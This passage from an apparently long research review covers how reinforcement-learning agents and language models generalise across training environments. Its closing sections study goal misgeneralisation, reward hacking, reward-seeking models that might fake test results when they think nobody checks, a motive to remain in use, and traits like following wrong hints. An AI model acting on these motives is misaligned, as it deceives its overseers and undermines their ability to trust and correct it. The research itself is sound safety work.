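Coverage is the total weight of the abilities that $e$ would add to the set, and core abilities count for more than minor ones such as formatting an answer. Redundancy is the similarity between the abilities in $e$ and those in the most similar environment already in the set. Conflict measures whether training on $e$ would undo progress elsewhere:

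$$\text{Conflict}(e,S) = \max_{e' \in S}\, \max\big(0,\ -\cos(g_e, g_{e'})\big)$$

Here $g_e$ is the change in the network's weights that would improve performance in $e$. If two such changes point in partly opposite directions, their cosine is negative, and improving performance in one environment tends to worsen it in the other.

Suppose an environment would add abilities with a total weight of 2, and its cosine similarity is 0.7 with one environment already in the set and −0.4 with another. Subtracting the absolute values of both similarities gives a gain of 2 − 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.9. Selection continues until the set covers every core ability, which took 30 environments.

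The table shows how Qwen3-VL-4B performed in 30 held-out environments after different kinds of training. Some environments require a single response, and others require a series of actions. All rows except the last use the same total amount of training.

| Training environments | Single response, success (%) | Series of actions, score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 170 available | 17.6 | 8.3 |
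| 30 chosen at random from each category | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen by the rule | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 41 chosen without the redundancy penalty | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| 34 chosen without the conflict penalty | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| All 170, with 5.7 times as much training | 20.5 | 9.8 |

Training on all the environments lowered the score for action sequences below the original model's, while training on the 30 selected ones raised it. The penalty for conflict mattered most. Without it, the score fell to 6.8, even though the environments still covered all the core abilities.

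With much more training, the full collection almost caught up on single responses, so the selected set's advantage is partly that it needs less training. The selected set also worked for InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, which scored 18.3% on single responses after training on the selected environments and 13.4% after training on the random ones.

The scores in the table are hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which training on 60 environments led to 36.4% success in held-out environments without selection by ability. The two tests may have used different scoring methods, so comparisons within each test are more reliable than comparisons between them.

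### How an agent observes its environment

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, found that a richer visual environment can help agents generalise. Their agents followed written instructions and were tested on new combinations of familiar words. One agent learned to find every object in a simulated room but to lift only some of them. It then lifted the others on command almost without error.

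The same kind of agent had more trouble with the word "not". Each room contained two objects, and an instruction such as "find a not box" meant the agent should go to the other object. The table shows how often it succeeded with objects it had learned to find but had never encountered in a "not" instruction.

| Objects used with "not" in training | Success in training | Success with other objects |
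|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With six training objects, the agent scored below chance (0.5). Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other five. With 100, a general meaning of "not" worked better than such a list, although the agent was still far from perfect.

How the agent saw the room also affected generalisation. The researchers taught agents to put three kinds of object on a bed and tested them with seven others. Agents succeeded in 40% of tests in a grid world with a fixed view from above, and in 63% in a three-dimensional room. Making the grid world's view move with the agent raised success to 60%, but also made the training task harder to learn. With a moving view, the agent always appears in the same place in the image, so what it learns in one part of the room is easier to apply in another.

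Another test compared an agent that could walk around two objects with a network that had to pick the right one from a single picture. Both trained with the same instructions and objects. With new combinations of colour and shape, the agent was right every time and the network was right 80% of the time. The agent's many views of each object probably helped, which supports researchers who emphasise experience within scenarios. But the network also did slightly worse in training, because it could not move closer to distant objects.

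These findings are compatible with the result that mixing visual puzzles hurt performance. The agents saw the same kinds of object from many angles and could learn what stayed the same. The six puzzles each had their own pictures and rules, so a model had fewer chances to reuse what it learned.

### The indoor-training effect

Varied training may help by preparing an agent for change, but agents sometimes do better when they train in conditions different from those they will face. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) report such cases in *The Indoor-Training Effect*. They give the analogy of a tennis player who learns the basics better indoors, away from the wind, and then plays better outdoors.

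The researchers created 60 variants of simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. To add noise, they changed the probability of every possible next state:

$$T_\delta(s,a,s') = \frac{|S|\,T(s,a,s') + \delta_{s'}}{|S| + \sum_{x}\delta_{x}}$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the original probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, $|S|$ is the number of states, and each $\delta$ is a random number that changes before every game. The noise makes some normally impossible events possible, such as a ghost jumping to a distant square.

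One group of agents trained in the original game and another in the noisy one, and the researchers tested both in the noisy game. The agents stored their value estimates in a table, and the researchers averaged the results of 500 agents for each condition. In many variants, the agents trained without noise scored higher. Similarly, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. An extended version of the paper, *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024), reports results consistent with these for DQN in Pac-Man.

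The effect was not universal. On average, the agents that trained in the test conditions did better when the two groups had tried different actions in different states. Bono and colleagues conclude that training without noise works when the agent still encounters the situations it will meet in the test. They also report correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong between the difference in experience and the reward gap. As they define the gap, however, a positive correlation would mean that agents trained without noise do relatively better when the difference in experience is larger. This contradicts their conclusion, so the definition may contain a mistake.

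One plausible explanation is that noise makes it harder to learn which actions are good. The agents moved each value estimate 5% of the way towards the latest outcome. If an estimate was zero and a chance collision lost the agent 200 points, the estimate fell by 10, even if the action had been the right one. An agent that trains without such accidents can get more accurate estimates from the same number of games. With unlimited training and a suitable learning rate, an agent trained in the noisy game should learn the best policy for the test conditions, and so do at least as well as one trained without noise.

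The result therefore weakens the case for adding noise more than the case for varying the task. Each agent trained and played on the same grid, with the same goal and walls, so the experiment did not test whether varied layouts or objects help agents generalise. The noise changed from game to game, but the agents could not observe how, so they could not learn to respond to each version differently. Distracting text added to an agent's observations differs from this noise because the agent can learn to ignore it.

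Sticky actions are still useful when they stop an agent from succeeding with a fixed list of moves. In Pac-Man, the ghosts moved at random even in the version without added noise, so a fixed list would already have been unreliable. Once a game is unpredictable enough to require closed-loop behaviour, more noise may only slow down learning.

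## Whether language-model agents learn transferable structure from reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights, so everything they learned about keys and doors came from their training. A language model has already been trained on text about keys, doors, shops and search engines before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can teach it a new skill, teach it to use what it learned from that text, or erase some of it.

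The generalisation gap can't tell these apart. If a model scores 90 where it trained and 30 somewhere else, the 30 could be an improvement or a loss. Researchers therefore compare the trained model with the same model before training:

$$\Delta_e = S_{\text{after}}(e) - S_{\text{before}}(e)$$

Here $S(e)$ is the success rate in an environment $e$ that was not part of the training. A negative $\Delta_e$ means negative transfer.

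Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes everything the model wrote in attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them. A model therefore needs some ability at a task before this kind of training can improve it, which is why many experiments begin with a supervised phase.

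### New names for the same actions

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce recorded correct answers. They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B supervised training, then continued with either method, using the same amount of compute for each.

In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It chose among compass directions such as "northeast" during training, but had to use relative directions such as "slightly left" in the test. In a card game, it had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests changed only what the model saw. The table gives the percentage of correct steps for navigation with new action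 names and the success rate for the other tests.

| Test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from text, new action names | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images, new action names | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Red cards after training on black ones | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
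| Other cities after training in New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

An accuracy of 1.3% is far worse than guessing, so the model probably kept answering with compass directions. It had scored 80.8% before this training, so it already knew how to use the new names. Supervised training destroyed that ability, while reinforcement learning preserved and slightly improved it. The gain in the new cities is much larger and looks more like a new skill.

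Reinforcement learning depended on a good starting point. In the card game, it failed in every run without the supervised phase, because the model's rambling answers earned no reward. When Chu's team started from a model with too much supervised training, reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under new rules. The model could revise its answers after feedback from a checking program, and success under the new card values rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.5 with one. Some of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from practice at correcting mistakes.

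### Varied instructions remove much of the difference

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute poor generalisation after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the fixed wording of the training prompts. A model can ignore instructions that never change, like the fixed line of text in the key-and-door room.

Researchers trained models on small Sokoban puzzles with one box, then tested them with the four moves renamed, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with supervised learning on fixed instructions, solved 98% of the original puzzles and none of the renamed ones. They then built a "fake" version in which the prompt gave the new names but the program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, which shows that it could still solve them but was ignoring the new names in the prompt.

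In another version of the training data, each example named the moves with four random words and explained what they meant. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| SFT, random names | 91 | 84 to 92 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
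| SFT, random names and written reasoning | 100 | 97 to 100 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| RL, fixed names | 90 | 55 to 76 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Varying the names taught the model to read them but did not help with harder puzzles. Including step-by-step reasoning in the training examples helped with those.

This result does not show that the two methods are equivalent. The written reasoning came from another model that had learned the puzzles by reinforcement learning, so the best supervised model was partly copying the results of that training. The comparison may also understate what reinforcement learning can do, because the Sokoban training rewarded matching an expert's move at each step rather than solving the puzzle. With Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning reached only 43% even on the original puzzles. Lin and colleagues also tested the card game but not the navigation task, where the difference had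 been largest.

How well supervised training generalises also depends on its length. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance on other kinds of problem first falls during training on long reasoning examples, then recovers and ends up above its starting level. Researchers who test a model too early can therefore mistake a temporary dip for a lasting failure. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for an explanation in the training data and proposes filtering the supervised examples to narrow the gap in generalisation between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

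### Small average gains in new environments

Xi and colleagues tested a larger change than renaming moves, which leaves the rest of a task intact. They trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments and tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, BabyAI, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in the game Minecraft) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). The table shows the scores of the seven-billion-parameter model.

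| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Across both model sizes, scores in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 points. In the other environments, they rose by an average of 3.3 points for the three-billion-parameter model and 3.4 for the larger one. More than half of the larger model's gain in other environments came from BabyAI, which was already the easiest. Without BabyAI as a test environment, that average gain would be 1.7 points.

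Some of the transfer came from better search queries. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into WebShop's search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the important details and found the right product more often, and its WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1.

The drop in WebShop score after training on BabyAI may have the opposite cause. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. Xi's team concluded from the agent's failures that it had come to depend on this list and could no longer reliably choose valid actions without it. This is plausible but untested, because they did not train an agent in BabyAI without the list. The smaller model's results complicate the explanation, because after the same training its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5.

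### Mostly losses in a similar experiment

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports a less encouraging result from experiments with Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and the science simulator ScienceWorld. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting versions. They gave one 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other a supervised warm-up on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

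Each version then trained in a single environment for 150 steps. The table gives success rates averaged over several late checkpoints and three runs, with training-environment scores in brackets. The version without the warm-up stayed near zero in ScienceWorld.

| Starting version and training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After 20 steps in WebShop** | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | – |
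| Trained in ALFWorld | (73.0) | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Trained in WebShop | 10.8 | (58.0) | 12.8 | – |
| Trained in Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | (48.5) | – |
| **After the warm-up** | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Trained in ALFWorld | (82.5) | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Trained in WebShop | 17.0 | (67.0) | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Trained in Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | (49.8) | 13.0 |
| Trained in ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | (38.2) |

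Scores fell in 16 of the 18 comparisons with other environments. For Xi's larger model, they rose in 15 of 20.

The choice of environments can't fully explain this contrast, because both studies measured transfer between ALFWorld and WebShop. Training in ALFWorld raised the larger Qwen model's WebShop score by 5.7 points, but it lowered Llama's by 19.2 points without the warm-up and 7.8 points with it. Training in WebShop lowered the larger Qwen model's ALFWorld score by 2.4 points, and Llama's by 15.0 points without the warm-up and 4.9 points with it.

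The models' different starting points are a more likely reason. Any of these environments can teach a model to write its actions in the required format and keep track of a long exchange, and both skills are useful in other environments. The Qwen models still had room to learn these skills, whereas Llama had already practised in at least one environment. Part of Llama's loss in WebShop is also due to forgetting, because one version had only just learned the task in 20 steps. Other differences between the models could matter too. Separating these explanations would require training both models from both kinds of starting point with the same settings.

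### Which environments do the least damage

After the warm-up, training in ScienceWorld best preserved performance in other environments, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism does not explain this order. The model scored 13.0 on ScienceWorld after training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, and 10.0 after training on ALFWorld's household tasks.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* instead points to how much information the agent has to process and how much planning the task requires. It measures information by the average length of an observation, and planning by the average length of an attempt, counting failures as 50 steps.

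| Environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two best environments have long observations and long attempts, while each of the other two has either short observations or short attempts. With only four environments, many other properties would fit the ranking equally well.

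A simpler possibility is that the more a model learns in its training environment, the more it loses in others. To test this, the researchers doubled the length of training in Sokoban, which raised the gain there to 68 points, more than the ALFWorld-trained model gained in ALFWorld. The Sokoban-trained model still did better than the ALFWorld-trained one in WebShop (36.9 compared with 30.5), but no longer in ScienceWorld (9.7 compared with 10.0). The amount learned in training therefore matters for performance elsewhere, but does not fully explain it.

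### Adding irrelevant text

To test the effect of longer observations more directly, researchers added text unrelated to the goal, such as a remark that the wall is blue, in half of the training attempts. The task, actions and reward stayed the same.

The added text raised scores in other environments in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain over all 15 was 2.8 points. The largest gains were between 7 and 10 points. For example, after training in Sokoban without the warm-up, the model scored 24.8 in WebShop with the added text and 15.0 without it. Scores in the training environment hardly changed. In most cases the added text only made the drop in scores smaller, and only one of the 15 scores ended above its starting level.

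The added text may help by giving the model practice at finding the relevant part of an observation, which is useful in any environment. The content of the text may also matter. One suggested addition for ALFWorld is a monitor that displays a random WebShop page, and a model trained with such pages might do better in WebShop just because it had kept reading them.

### Warm-up and step-by-step reasoning

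The supervised warm-up helped the model retain its performance in the environments it covered. After training in Sokoban, the model's WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 without the warm-up, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. The effect was reversed for Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover. After training in WebShop, the model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with the warm-up, but barely changed without it (12.5 before and 12.8 after). A warm-up thus seems to preserve some knowledge while making the rest easier to lose.

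The models normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When the researchers switched this off for both training and testing, scores in other environments were lower in 13 of the 17 reported comparisons. The worst case was the model trained in ALFWorld after the warm-up, which scored 30.5 in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0 without it.

Reasoning did not always help in the training environment. After the warm-up, training in Sokoban raised the success rate there by 60.7 points without reasoning and by 35.7 with it. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* suggests that a model trained without reasoning can learn patterns that work only in its training environment, and that writing out its reasoning makes it less likely to rely on them. But the models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so some of their loss on unfamiliar tasks may be because those tasks are harder to do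 without reasoning, whatever the training taught.

### Search skills from one fictional world

Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) found in *PhantomEnvironments* that training in a single artificial world can be enough to teach an agent a useful skill, even though habits learned in one environment may not work elsewhere. They used a program to generate 1,000 fictional people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies, and a short templated article about each. The agent had to search these articles to answer questions such as "Who is the friend of a parent of Alice?" The longest questions required following seven such links.

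The researchers trained four small models on about 55,000 questions, then tested them on real questions about Wikipedia articles. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 64.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.1 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 44.7 |
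| SynthWorlds, real names | 23.6 | 39.1 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 15.6 | 40.6 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 35.4 |

The agents also did as well in a new fictional world of the same size as the one they had trained on, and only slightly worse in a world of 10,000 people. They can't have relied on memorised facts, because the new worlds shared none with the old one. The Qwen models learned to increase their number of searches roughly in proportion to the number of links in a question.

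Real training data had a different weakness, in that it seemed to make Qwen2.5-3B rely more on remembered facts. SynthWorlds has two versions of the same questions, one with real names and one with invented names, so a higher score on the real version suggests that a model is drawing on remembered facts. Qwen2.5-3B scored 8 points higher on the real version before training and 11 points higher after training on real questions. The gap disappeared after training in the fictional world. Training on real data led to better results on the three older benchmarks, which rely on the same edition of Wikipedia as that data. On the newer benchmarks, the Qwen models did better after training in the fictional world.

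This result weakens the claim that an agent needs many worlds, but not the case for variety in training. The single world supplied 55,000 different questions, each of which the agent saw only once. The questions drew on the same people and articles but required the agent to follow different links. The tests used the same search tool and answer format as the training, so they show transfer to new content but not to a new set of actions.

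Training on more complicated questions did not always help. When Kabra's team added conditions to the questions, such as a friend whose hobby is reading, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool. An unusual hobby in the query was often enough to find the right article without breaking the question down. Xi's untrained model had the same habit in WebShop, and training on SearchQA removed it. Training on search tasks can therefore create or remove this habit, depending on which questions earn reward.

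### Training in several environments

Training in a second environment need not erase what a model learned in the first. When Xi and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3. It scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly higher than a model trained only there.

Harmful habits also carried over. Training in TextCraft alone raised the WebShop score to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10.0 points higher in ALFWorld than one trained in the reverse order. Xi's team suggests that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first step towards SearchQA, which gives little feedback and is strict about answers.

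Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. This shows that one model can learn all five, but it doesn't measure transfer, because no environment was left out of training.

### Building environments at scale

Companies are nevertheless spending heavily on new environments. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that major AI laboratories have considered budgets of more than $1 billion a year for them, and that start-ups have raised hundreds of millions of dollars to supply them. Researchers also generate environments automatically. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that define an environment with explicit rules or code from methods that train a neural network to simulate one. Code makes feedback easier to check, while a neural network can produce a wider range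 of situations.

In SPADE, a single language model writes environments as computer programs and also learns to solve them. For each environment $e$, it writes a hint as well. Its reward as a designer is

$$r_{\text{design}}(e) = R(e \text{ with hint}) - R(e \text{ without hint})$$

where $R$ is how well the model does as a solver. If it succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, the design earns 0.5. An impossible environment earns 0 because the hint doesn't help, and so does one that the model can already solve every time. The reward therefore favours environments that are possible but still too hard for the model, much as the learnability score did in Kinetix.

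The designer also draws on documents from a large text collection and on a memory of its earlier environments, rather than relying only on its existing knowledge. With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE beat the best fixed-environment method by an average of 5.3 points on eight held-out tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, a test of using software tools.

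These results favour environments that adapt as the agent improves. They don't show how much each additional environment contributes, because the environments' difficulty and content changed together. Li's team found that researchers have good methods for checking whether environments work correctly, but have done much less work on measuring their diversity. The field also lacks scaling laws that predict how an agent's abilities grow with its environments. In Zhu's experiments, agents learned more from 30 environments chosen by ability than from all 170, which suggests that the number of environments alone would be a poor predictor.

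### A reasoning model that controls a robot

Tang, Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the robot tasks on which imitation had led to so much replaying, in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026). They used Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reads text and images. At each step, it receives camera images, reasons in writing and outputs the gripper's next position. Ordinary control software then moves the arm. The model received no demonstrations, only a reward of 1 for completing a task.

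Before training, the model succeeded in 1.6% of episodes on the LIBERO benchmark. The model learns nothing when all its attempts fail, so Tang's team first trained it on three of the four groups of tasks and left out the long ones, where its success rate was only 0.4%. After this stage, it solved 39.0% of the long tasks without having practised them. Training on all four groups then raised its overall success rate to 74.4%.

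The table compares this model with π0.5, which learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task. The last three rows come from LIBERO-PRO.

| Test | π0.5 | Qwen3.8-27B after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |
| Objects in swapped positions | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| Average of four kinds of change | 53.3 | 62.1 |

π0.5 was better as long as the demonstrated movement still worked, including when the instruction had new wording or the objects looked different. When the movement had to change, the reasoning model was far ahead.

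The gap on different tasks may be smaller than it appears, because Tang and colleagues used the published LIBERO-PRO scores for π0.5, which may have been measured with outdated instructions. But even with the correct instruction, π0.5 reached only 26%, less than half of 57.4%.

The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the difference, because the reasoning model is also much larger and generates reasoning before every move. Cutting that reasoning to about a quarter of its usual length lowered the model's success on the original tasks from 74.4% to 21.9%. GPT-6 Astra, which Tang's team did not train, reached 80.6% through the same interface at its highest reasoning setting. A sufficiently capable general model can therefore do these tasks without task-specific training. Reinforcement learning may mainly have taught the smaller model to turn an understanding of the scene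 and the instruction into accurate movements.

This skill carried over to other robots, though unevenly. In a different simulator with a two-armed robot, the model trained only on LIBERO picked up objects in 39.9% of episodes, up from 10.7% before training, but its success at pushing blocks into line rose only from 13.0% to 17.0%. After further training on these two tasks in simulation, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials of the same tasks on a real two-armed robot of another type. The version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in seven, and the original model in none.

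After the training, the model's average score across nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision fell by only 0.15 points. But none of those tests involves a long series of actions in an unfamiliar environment, the kind of task on which Llama did worse after training in ALFWorld or WebShop.

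## Whether the structure that transfers is the one the designers intended

Training on varied scenarios favours whatever works in all of them. That may be the task the designers intended, or some other regularity that every scenario happens to share. An agent can learn the wrong regularity without memorising anything, and it will still do well on new scenarios from the same generator, so the generalisation gap does not reveal the error.

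### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every level. The deeper network in Cobbe's experiments solved nearly all new levels after training on an unlimited supply, but an agent following either rule could have done so. More levels from the same generator would not have distinguished the two rules, because the coin would have been at the far right in those too.

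In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but tended to run to the right-hand end whether or not the coin was there. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. Agents made the mistake less often when the researchers also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

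A rough calculation suggests why a few levels can matter. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in 2% of the training levels, and an agent running right picks it up by accident in half of those. Running right then succeeds in 99% of levels and going for the coin in 100%. The difference is only one percentage point, but over many updates it consistently favours going for the coin.

An agent can still follow a shortcut for part of its training, even when the shortcut doesn't fit most episodes, before it learns the better rule. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a piece of cheese, which was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and at a random location in the others. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top left region, passing through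 the cheese if it could. Only in the last phase did it go straight to the cheese.

The order of training tasks may matter too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They suggest that salient features helped drive the agents' later behaviour.

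### A regularity that every environment shares

A designer who notices the problem can easily fix it by moving the coin. But in all reinforcement learning, however varied the environments are, something scores the agent's behaviour. For a language model, this is usually a program or another model, called a grader. A language model has already learned about tests and graders from its training text, so it could learn reward-seeking, which means choosing actions by predicting what will score highly, regardless of what the task was meant to achieve.

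Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known game-playing agent that earned points by steering its boat in circles. The agent was hacking its reward, but it was not seeking reward in this sense because it had no concept of a grader. A model that refrains from faking a test result because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it. That model behaves as the designers wanted, but it could start faking results if it concluded that nobody was checking.

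### A toy model of how variety could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong from March 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to ask when training would produce this habit. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. The expected reward in one environment is then

$$J = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

where $p$ is the chance of an attempt with reward-seeking reasoning, $r$ the average reward of such attempts, and $l$ the average reward of the others. The post calls $l$ the local skill, because it consists of habits that work in one environment and may not carry over to another.

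Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1, of an underlying number that training adjusts. The push on each underlying number is the rate at which $J$ rises with it. For example, suppose that reward-seeking reasoning is rare but useful, with $p = 0.01$, $r = 0.6$ and $l = 0.4$, and that all three numbers are equally easy to change:

| What training changes | Push | Value |
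|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward-seeking, $p$ | $p(1-p)(r-l)$ | 0.002 |
| Skill at reward-seeking, $r$ | $p\,r(1-r)$ | 0.002 |
| Local skill, $l$ | $(1-p)\,l(1-l)$ | 0.24 |

In a single environment, local skill improves so much faster that it soon catches up, and reward-seeking loses its advantage. But if the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully between environments and local skills do not carry over at all, the small pushes on $p$ add up. This is the shared-update argument for variety again, with an unintended habit as the shared part. The push on $p$ equals the push on local skill once the number of environments reaches

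$$N = \frac{l(1-l)}{p\,(r-l)}$$

This number is 120 in the example. It would be 12 if $p$ started at 0.1, and 1,200 if $p$ started at 0.001. The post finds a similar pattern. On a log-log graph, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to dominate after training falls along a roughly straight line as the starting chance rises.

Equal pushes are not enough for reward-seeking to become dominant, because local skill only has to rise from 0.4 to 0.6 to cancel the advantage, while $p$ has to climb from 1%. If only $p$ is shared across 120 environments, the equations imply that it reaches about 1.6% by the time local skill catches up. If skill at reward-seeking is shared too, $r$ rises along with $l$, so the advantage persists and $p$ rises sharply. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether getting better at satisfying one grader also makes a model better at satisfying others.

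### Objections to the toy model

*Physics of RL* calls some of its assumptions strong and unrealistic. It assumes that reward-seeking is either present or absent in an attempt, that transfer from different environments adds up, and that a model can eventually reach a perfect score with or without reasoning about reward. It also assumes that progress in attempts with reward-seeking does not help attempts without it, or the reverse. In practice, a model that learns to write better code can use that skill whether or not it is thinking about the grader. The post suggests that reward-seeking would win more easily if it benefited from task-specific skills like this one.

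A reader argued in the comments that the model should include how hard a skill is to learn. If reward-seeking works everywhere, it is easier to learn than thousands of local skills, and training might converge on it however rare it is at the start. But if it only works on top of the local skills, the agent has to learn those anyway, and the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile. Another commenter thought it quite plausible that motives tied to a particular context would make the best strategies easier to find than a general desire for reward would.

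Commenters also questioned whether the model's equations describe reward-seeking in particular, since they apply equally to any habit that raises reward and carries over to other environments. A general skill need not be reward-seeking. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader.

According to *Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research essay on the motives that training might select for, widely applicable patterns of thought may have an advantage because more situations reinforce them. But the essay treats seeking reward on the current task as only one of several simple, widely applicable motives. A model might instead aim to remain in use, even if that meant getting less reward. The essay says it is "far from certain" that any motive of this kind will arise.

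### Traits that spread without earning reward

A habit can also spread without causing success, as long as it tends to occur in the attempts that succeed. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes the answer's probability. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

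$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a suggestion from the user. If a training step makes the agreeing answers 4% more likely on average and the others 4% less likely, the covariance is 0.02, and the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 52%. The equation does not depend on why the agreeing answers became more likely. For traits inside the network, the equation has another term, because a change in the weights can alter how strongly the same answer activates the trait.

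To test this, Soubki's team trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, but the researchers varied how often the hint was right. They then asked the model 512 questions twice each, with a different wrong hint each time, and measured how often changing the hint changed the answer.

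Models whose training hints were right at least 50% of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Hints hardly influenced models whose training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, or models trained without hints. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. But one that is right half the time is useful to a small model that cannot yet work out $(36+22)\times 6$, even though calculating the answer correctly would earn twice the reward. In the toy model's terms, following the hint was an easy strategy with an early advantage.

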